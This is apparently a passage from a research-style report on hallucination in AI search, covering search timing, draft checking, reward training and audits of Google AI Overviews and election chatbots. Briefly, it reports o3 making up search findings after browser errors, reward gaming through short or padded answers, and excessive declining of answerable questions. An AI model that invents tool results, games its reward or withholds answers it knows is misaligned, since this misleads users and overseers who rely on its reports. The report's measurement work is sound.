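It is harder to say what browsing contributed. stephenvantran.pages.dev's *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post citing Mashable, gives GPT-5.2 Thinking a rate of 10.9%, apparently without browsing. Setting 10.9% beside "below 1%" suggests an enormous effect, but the larger figure may be a share of answers and the smaller one is a share of claims. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* itself warns that rates per claim are far lower than rates per answer, since most answers contain many claims. If each of eight independent claims has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains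 at least one error is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

The most recent figures that separate results with and without web access are for GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI reported 26.8% fewer hallucinations than GPT-5.2 Instant with web access and 19.7% fewer without it, according to AI Tool Briefing's *GPT-5.3 Instant Review*. These percentages compare the two models, so they don't measure how much search helped either one.

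OpenAI's reports from the summer of 2026 compare new models with old ones on deliberately difficult prompts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, uses conversations in which users had complained of a factual error. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported error much less often. The second result needs some caution because, where GPT-5.5 made the reported error, the conversation was selected for that failure, and almost any other model would repeat it less often.

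OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports a larger gain for Sol, which made about 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts, including a set of difficult medical, legal and financial ones. A smaller model, Luna, cut errors by more than 60% on that high-stakes set and by about 30% on the other two. Models have clearly become more accurate, but comparing them can't separate better searching from better memory. To show the difference, a developer would have to publish results with and without search, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

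### When to search

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined when models should search. It tested GPT-5.5, which is newer than the models in HalluHard, and six open-weight models. One task asked for descriptions of 500 people, places and other subjects that had come up in real ChatGPT conversations. Each model worked under three rules: never search, always search, or decide for itself. A language model then extracted the claims and scored the descriptions for factual accuracy from 0 to 1.

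| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself (how often it searched) | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |

Search added 0.11 to 0.15 to the scores of the three open-weight models in the table and almost nothing to GPT-5.5's. This is partly because the maximum score is 1, so search could add at most 0.15 to GPT-5.5's average and could only lower the score of a description that was already perfect.

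Many descriptions got worse with search. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 150 descriptions that scored at least 0.9 without search, and 48 of them fell to a lower score band when it had to search. Of its other 350 descriptions, 154 moved to a higher band. The average of 0.76 doesn't show either change. On SealQA, DeepSeek-R1 also got questions wrong with search that it had answered correctly without it.

The last column of the table uses the higher-scoring of two answers to each question. No working system could choose this way, because it would need to know both scores first. The real room for improvement is probably smaller than the gap between 0.85 and 0.94, because GPT-5.5 ran with some randomness. Two attempts under the same rule would score differently, and taking the higher score raises the average even if search makes no difference.

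Search failed to help for several reasons. Mistral never used the search tool, although using it would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. When Wu and colleagues asked the models whether they needed help, the replies poorly predicted whether search would improve the answer. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after replying that it did not need to.

Models that search may receive too little text. The search tool that Wu and colleagues built returned at most five results, each with a title, a snippet and a link, so the model did not receive facts further down the page. This resembles the PDF problem in HalluHard. A developer can check for this problem by comparing a log of the pages a model opened with the pages it cited.

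A search can also fail completely. OpenAI tested this by giving its models questions that required browsing and making every call to the browser return an error. The honest response is to report the failure. OpenAI classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, for instance because the model made up search findings, compared with 11% for GPT-5 thinking. Four months later, OpenAI reported a rate of 9.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Users who are told "I searched the web" therefore also need a working link.

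Wu and colleagues tried to improve models' decisions about when to search by using a probe that predicts, from a model's internal state, whether its answer without search will be good enough. With the probe, Mistral searched for 73% of the subjects and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 0.72 to 0.76. The probe cut Qwen3-30B-IT's search rate from 95% to 68%, and its score fell by only 0.01.

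A second kind of probe, meant to predict whether the search would help, brought little improvement. This is harder to predict because it depends on what the search engine returns as well as on what the model has learned. For now, a developer can estimate fairly well when a model lacks the knowledge to answer, but not when a web search will supply it.

### Checking a finished draft

Search before writing gives a model better material. A system can also let the model write first and then check the draft. In *chain-of-verification*, the model goes through four steps:

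1. It drafts an answer.
2. It writes a question to test each important fact in the draft.
3. It answers each question separately.
4. It revises the draft where the new answers disagree with it.

In the Harwick Bridge example, the model might generate the question "What did Anna Holt publish in 1934?" If it had made up the article, it may now give a different title or none, and then revise its original answer because of the contradiction. In its basic form, this method uses no sources, so a model that has learned a wrong date will repeat it, just as it would if asked the same question several times.

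Joseph added retrieval to the checking step in a system for engineers, so that the system looks up each test question in standards and design files. On FActScore, the percentage of claims that the evidence supports, chain-of-verification alone scored 55.9, retrieval alone scored 60.8, and the combination scored 71.4. The headline improvement of 28% is relative to chain-of-verification alone. The improvement over retrieval alone, the stronger alternative, is 17%.

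Recall also rose, from 0.38 with chain-of-verification alone and 0.46 with retrieval alone to 0.50 with both, which suggests that the system did more than delete doubtful claims. Five mechanical engineers, working independently of the system's own checker, rated a sample of 100 answers and gave the combination 4.6 out of 5 for factual accuracy, against 3.8 for chain-of-verification. The evidence is still modest, because the study used old models and reported no score for a model with neither method, so it can't show how much checking improves an ordinary answer. Some of the remaining errors came from the sources, including the 8% that involved outdated engineering standards.

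Haque and colleagues tested their tiered system, which searches trusted sites and then the open web when its confidence in the first draft is low, on questions from five benchmarks. The system used a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model from another company, Gemma 3 27B, compared each final answer with Llama's unaided answer. It rated the system's answer better on 83.7% of questions about who held a post between two dates, but on only 50.0% of general-knowledge questions, which Llama could often answer well enough without searching. The system tied in 45 of the 150 general-knowledge comparisons and lost in 30.

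Gemma's preferences don't show which answers contain fewer errors, because it might choose a fuller answer with one more mistake. Haque and colleagues give no hallucination rate for the unaided answers. Their rates for the system, mostly between 13% and 21% of claims, were measured against the same retrieved documents that the system used to write its answers, so an error in those documents would go undetected. The 83.7% figure covers only 86 of the 150 questions because the search account ran out of quota on the other 64.

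The analysis of the losses is more useful than the win rates. In about 14 cases, the system accepted a false assumption in the question. When asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, it found pages about his 2022 win and confirmed the second title. Comparing an answer with its sources can miss this kind of error, because each retrieved fact is accurate and the mistake is in the question. In about nine cases, a retrieved page led the system onto a side topic.

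How a system should revise a false claim depends on what is wrong with it. If the draft gives 1934 as the year the Harwick Bridge opened and a reliable page gives 1932, the model can correct the year. If Holt's article never existed, the claim has no correct version and the model should delete it. The claim filters in the previous section can only delete claims. If four of a draft's ten claims are false, deleting them leaves six true claims and correcting them leaves ten, but the error rate is zero either way. A study therefore has to report the number of true claims before and after revision to show whether the false ones were deleted or corrected.

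On one benchmark that Haque and colleagues used, 116 of 150 answers (77%) were denials with no claims to score, although the researchers describe only 39% of its questions as having a false or unresolved premise. This suggests a lot of withholding, perhaps more than the questions warranted.

### Training with a checker as the reward

Checking every answer takes time and money. A developer can do much of this work once by using the checker in training, so that the model learns to make fewer errors without looking anything up when it answers.

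Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with what they call a *binary retrieval-augmented reward*. They took the training questions from real conversations with chatbots and collected up to ten web pages for each question in advance. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared the whole answer with the most relevant passages. The reward was 1 if the larger model found no contradiction and 0 if it found any.

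The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Each answer's *advantage* is

(*r* − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose two of eight answers pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two that pass get an advantage of about 1.7 and the six that fail get about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from the question.

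A model could earn a reward of 1 every time by writing almost nothing. Training therefore aims for the highest value of

expected reward − β × distance from the original model

where the distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved since training began, and β sets how much that counts. When Chen and colleagues set β too low, the model did learn to give very short, uninformative answers. With a higher β it kept most of its old habits and changed mainly where it had been making errors.

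The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. VeriScore, the method from the section on splitting answers, served as an alternative reward based on the share of supported claims. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers Qwen3-8B's responses on general requests.

| Training method | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval | Average of ten tests of other abilities |
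|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Learning from pairs of more and less factual answers | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

A reward for general quality made long answers less accurate because the judge rewarded detail more than truth. VeriScore's reward did nearly as well as the binary one on long answers but lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by over 12 points. The model had learned to add true but irrelevant facts and to replace specific statements with vague ones that are hard to get wrong. Amatya and colleagues found similar padding in a model trained with a reward that grew with the number of supported claims. Under the binary reward, padding doesn't help, and each additional claim is another chance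 to lose the whole reward.

Most of the errors disappeared, but correct claims didn't replace them. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Wrong claims fell from about 21 per biography to 5. This is an improvement, because a reader gets about the same true information in half the space, but the model didn't learn the facts it had been getting wrong.

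The short questions show the same pattern. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% and the model declined 55.2% of the questions. That leaves 18.0% right, compared with about 20% before training. The model gave up roughly two right answers per hundred questions to avoid 44 wrong ones. When Chen and colleagues made it answer everything, it got 20.6% right, almost exactly as many as before, so it still had the knowledge it was declining to use. (The paper's summary describes the changes on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers. These are percentage points. The relative reductions are larger, about 62% and 43%.)

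Chen and colleagues used a different checker for the final test, which makes the result more credible. GPT-4.1 split the answers into claims and GPT-4.1 mini checked them for support, whereas in training a Qwen model checked only for contradictions in the answer as a whole. The results on other abilities are slightly less credible because Chen and colleagues stopped training whenever a score on one of those tests fell by more than 10%, which means they used the same tests to help choose the model and to assess it. The small model was also still unreliable despite its large relative gain, since more than a third of the claims in its long answers were wrong.

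A reward that penalises only contradictions can also miss fabrications about obscure subjects, even though it catches errors about well-documented ones. If a model invents an article by Anna Holt, probably no web page shows that the article doesn't exist, so the checker finds no contradiction and gives the full reward. Requiring positive support for every claim would fix this, but it would also penalise true claims that the ten stored pages happened to omit. A simpler remedy is to look up every cited work in a catalogue during training and withhold the reward if one is missing.

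## How well deployed products match their sources

Auditors of a finished AI search product have only its answers and links to work with, whereas researchers who turn a model's search tool on and off control what the model can read. Most audits of these products therefore measure whether the linked pages support the answers, whether the answers are right, or a mixture of the two.

### One claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews

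Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) have since run a large independent audit of the summaries at issue in the Munich case. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, they put 55,393 trending American searches through an automated browser between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%). It did so for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

The researchers judged support in three steps:

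1. They downloaded the text of the pages that each overview cited, leaving out social media and video sites.
2. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overview into atomic claims, about 13 on average.
3. The same model compared each claim with the full text of all the downloaded pages and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
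|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same statement | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. | That time for the 2025 ceremony, and a typical length | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* is Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a film director | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Artemis II orbits the Moon | A flight around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
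| Omitted | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS | 7.0% |

The last three labels count as unsupported and together cover 10,816 of the 98,020 claims, or 11.0%. Omission was the most common failure, with 2.6 times as many claims as direct contradiction.

This test is lenient in that a claim passes if any page cited in the overview supports it, even if the link beside the claim leads to a different page.

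Two annotators checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label. They agreed with all 60 "unsupported" verdicts and 38 of the 40 "supported" ones. In both disagreements, the model had overstated the support. One of the two was among the 20 "clear" verdicts, a label the model gave to nearly 83,000 claims. If one in 20 of all "clear" verdicts is wrong, about 4,100 claims have too favorable a label, although some of those might only drop to "vague". A sample of 20 is too small to estimate the error rate reliably. The model also missed about one in six of the facts in a sample of 100 overviews, so those went unchecked.

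### Why an unsupported claim may be true

"Omitted" means only that none of the downloaded pages mentioned the claim. Coachella tickets may well be on sale at AXS.

Some of the missing support was probably on pages that the researchers didn't download. About 14% of the links led to social media and video sites. Overviews with at least one such link contained 5,658 of the claims labelled "incorrect" or "omitted". If those sites supported every one of these claims, the unsupported rate would be

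(10,816 − 5,658) / 98,020 ≈ 5.3%

That assumption is very generous, so the real effect of the missing pages is probably smaller.

Live data also lowered the share of supported claims. In the climate category, only 48% of claims had support, mainly because people had searched for the weather. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from live feeds, and the figures had changed by the time the researchers downloaded the cited weather pages. The overviews may have been right when Google displayed them.

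This audit doesn't detect the opposite error, a false claim that matches its source. Google's overview about Cwmbran's roundabouts would have passed because it matched the driving-school page below it. The 11% figure measures groundedness, so the share of false claims could be higher or lower.

### Better sources, same problem

Xu and colleagues report that source quality and claim support were largely independent, though they give no figure for the relationship. This suggests that Google would not greatly reduce unsupported claims by citing better websites.

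The sites cited in Google's overviews were fairly credible. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of credibility ratings, they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. They had no advantage over the links near the top of the page, where people look first. In comparisons within the same search, the first three ordinary links averaged 0.75 and the overview's sources averaged 0.74.

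*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) covers 24,000 searches in 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. It found that AI search gave more prominence to low-credibility sources than traditional search did. Part of the disagreement may come from how far down the page each team looked. The searches, dates and credibility ratings also differed.

Better support from cited pages may not make an answer more accurate. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026 from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. GPT-4.1 scored the overviews using criteria that doctors had written for each question. The scores for accuracy and completeness had almost no correlation with the share of statements that the cited pages supported (0.01, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Overviews without citations earned 40% of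 the available points, compared with 39% for those with citations.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may write mostly from what it learned in training, or may write first and look for matching pages afterwards. In either case, a link beside a claim wouldn't show where the claim came from. They can't confirm either explanation from their data, because they had no overviews written without access to search.

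### Three rates for one product

Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had citations and could be checked. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, but this advice appeared on none of the cited pages.

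In the audit of trending searches, health was the best-supported topic, with 94.8% of claims supported. The other audit covered the same product and broad subject in the same year but found about 43% unsupported, compared with about 5% in this one.

Several differences help to explain the gap:

- The HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often included a patient's circumstances, while most trending searches were only a few words long.
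- Agnoli and colleagues counted a factual statement without a citation separately, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited.
- The health audit used HallOumi, a small verifier that turned out to be stricter than people. On 100 statements, human coders found support for 67% and HallOumi for 54%.

The 56.7% already includes a correction for HallOumi's strictness. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the correction relies on so few human labels.

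Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, ran a third test with The New York Times. It used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA. Search Engine Land reports that AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Over the same period, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Combining the figures gives the share of answers that were both correct and supported:

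October: 0.85 × 0.63 ≈ 54%

February: 0.91 × 0.44 ≈ 40%

Google's answers had become more accurate but harder to verify. The calculation is approximate because Oumi could check whether the sources supported an answer only when every link led to a specific passage it could find.

### The same questions every day

A single test can't show whether a product will give the same answer tomorrow. Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions covered simple facts and contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots were apparently Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the five named in TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

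The staff used five criteria:

| Criterion | What the staff looked for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims, no hallucination, a fair account of the evidence |
| Transparency | Uncertainty, good sources, admitted limits, fact kept apart from opinion |
| Timeliness | Current information, and a warning when it may be out of date |
| Consistency | The same substance on different days and in response to different wordings |
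| Civic responsibility | Balance, and no amplification of misinformation |

Few product audits look at whether a chatbot separates fact from opinion. Full Fact's audit does, but it combines this with citing sources and admitting uncertainty in a single transparency criterion, so a low mark wouldn't show which of the three was lacking. The main weakness it reports under transparency is that chatbots attributed claims to sources inconsistently.

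Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented old policies or figures as current. Several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had different ones. A page about one place can seem to support a claim about another, as with Virginia Tech's fees.

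Chatbots clearly failed to stay consistent in a few cases, including one in which a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer. If a chatbot answers a question correctly nine days in ten, an auditor who asks it once will probably pass the chatbot, but one user in ten will still get a wrong answer.

Google's overviews change over time too. Many trending searches came up on more than one day, so Xu and colleagues could compare 17,867 pairs of results for the same search. Where both results included an overview, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of pairs, and the set of cited pages was identical in 0.24%. This doesn't measure contradictions, since different wording can express the same facts, but an auditor's saved copy may differ from what the next user reads.

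In a separate analysis in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several chatbots gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles about this material, so a chatbot may not find or use a correction even when one exists.

### Voting answers before the midterms

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a study of seven AI products before the American elections of November 2026. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran it for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The study covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity, and Google's Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews.

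In October, seven AI chatbots gave wrong or outdated information in 13.9% of their answers about voting logistics, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR story. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The overall rate is a poor guide to any particular product, because Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

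Anthropic replied that the researchers had run part of the study through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from that interface with answers from the website and found them similar. Outsiders could check this if the nonprofit published both sets of answers. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

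OpenAI's objection concerned a different test, in which NPR's journalists pressed five chatbots to suggest candidates. The company said that the journalists had set out to get a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way. The objection is reasonable for the candidate lists, but it doesn't apply to questions about how and when to vote.

In a second test, The Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every American county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). In 48% of cases, the chatbot didn't name the address's congressional district. When it did, it was wrong 22% of the time. Of all the guides, about 11% (0.52 × 0.22) named the wrong district and 41% named the right one. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but only because they usually named no district.

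Some errors came from the sources. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on a small voter-guide website that labels much of its content as AI-generated.

Google told the Post that its systems automatically compare AI Mode's claims with trusted data. Yet for one Maryland address, AI Mode named the wrong district and listed a retiring congressman as a candidate. One failure doesn't show how well the system works overall.

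### Why the audits' rates don't share a scale

Earlier audits mostly tested older versions of the products. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, a test version of Grok-3, and Gemini. The tools often guessed when they should have declined to answer, and some made up links. The paid tools gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones.

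In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a study of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries asked the assistants questions about the news and found that 45% of the answers misrepresented it, according to Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025). The union's deputy director general, quoted by Connor, called the failings "systemic, cross-border, and multilingual".

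In *Hallucination-free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools that companies had marketed to lawyers as free of hallucination. Xu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that giving a model retrieved documents doesn't eliminate hallucinations or citation errors.

Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a May 2026 study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok by the company Forum AI. The study's main finding was that 90% of answers about elections failed.

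| Audit | Questions | Unit | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | Trending searches | Atomic claim | Cited pages contradict it, disagree or omit it | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, 2026 | Health questions | Cited statement | Its cited pages don't support it | About 43% |
| Oumi, February 2026 | Short factual questions | Correct answer | Linked pages don't fully support it | 56% |
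| Voting study reported by McQue, October 2026 | Voting logistics | Answer | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg, 2026 | Elections | Answer | Poor accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Broadcasters' study, in Above the Law, 2025 | News | Answer | A significant problem of any kind | 45% |

A failure rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts claims or whole overviews. In the overviews that Xu and colleagues checked, 11% of claims lacked support, but only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, so 58% contained at least one unsupported claim.

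Failure rates depend just as much on what counts as a failure. In the Forum AI study, 90% of the election answers failed on at least one criterion, but nearly 36% contained a factual error. The blog post *Fake (AI) News* gives a similar breakdown of the broadcasters' study, in which 45% of answers failed. It reports that 31% of all answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems, so more than half of the failed answers had no major inaccuracy. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

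A buyer can't convert one of these rates into another without the underlying answers. The practical way to compare the candidate products is to run them all on the buyer's own questions, in the same week, with the same marking rules.

Few audits compare AI products with what people would have found without them, so their error rates alone don't show whether the products leave people worse informed. NPR and NewsGuard made such a comparison in August 2026, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots were less likely than search engines to pass on falsehoods unchallenged, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. On average, the chatbots correctly debunked about three-quarters of the false stories, according to NPR.

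The Tow Center test implicitly compares AI products with traditional search, but the comparison favors search. The researchers chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results, so traditional search was guaranteed a perfect record.

### Whether citations help readers catch errors

Google argued in Munich that users can follow the links. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 560 American adults on the effect of having search results in front of them. Each participant saw nine questions with answers written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1. Three answers were correct, three contained a small error and three a large one. One correct answer said that swallowed gum normally passes through the body, and the version with a small error added that it can often block the intestines.

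One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results. Everyone rated the answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

| Average rating | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Answers with a small error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
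| Answers with a large error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results helped people tell good answers from bad. People rated correct answers 0.32 points higher than answers with a small error when they had no search results, 0.62 points higher when they were given results, and 0.74 points higher when they searched for themselves. Compared with people who had no results, only those who searched for themselves rated correct answers higher, and they were also more confident in those ratings.

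Even with search results, the small errors still received an average rating of about 3.4, above the middle of the scale. Small errors matter most in practice because current models rarely make large ones, such as the claim that swallowed gum causes uncontrollable laughter.

Citations in real chatbot answers are likely to help less than these search results did. About 91% of the results contained a correct answer, because they came from a separate search for the question. The links a chatbot chooses may lead to pages that repeat its mistake or don't address the claim. The participants also had the results on their screens or were told to search, while most users have to decide to check.

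Many users seem not to click through to the sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The reported figure is higher for Google. *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview* (Tobitt, 2025) describes a survey of 1,000 American adults for a marketing agency, in which 85% said they clicked on a website link at least sometimes after reading an overview and 4.4% said they never did.

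Both figures are self-reported, and "sometimes" could mean once a month. Behaviour is better evidence, and a field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues found that overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Agnoli and colleagues, citing 2025 work by the Pew Research Center, say that users rarely check an overview against its sources. Even a click doesn't prove that someone checked a claim, since they may just have wanted to read more.

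Citations can influence readers who never open them. Agnoli and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people trusted a model's answers more when the answers included citations. That extra trust is misplaced in health overviews, where including citations made no difference to accuracy.

Developers have a commercial reason to be wary of making answers easier to check. In the 560-person experiment, participants with search results gave the models an overall rating of about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 in the group without. Nahar and colleagues note that the participants had no personal need for the answers. A lawyer might rate a product more highly if it helped them catch its mistake before they filed a document.
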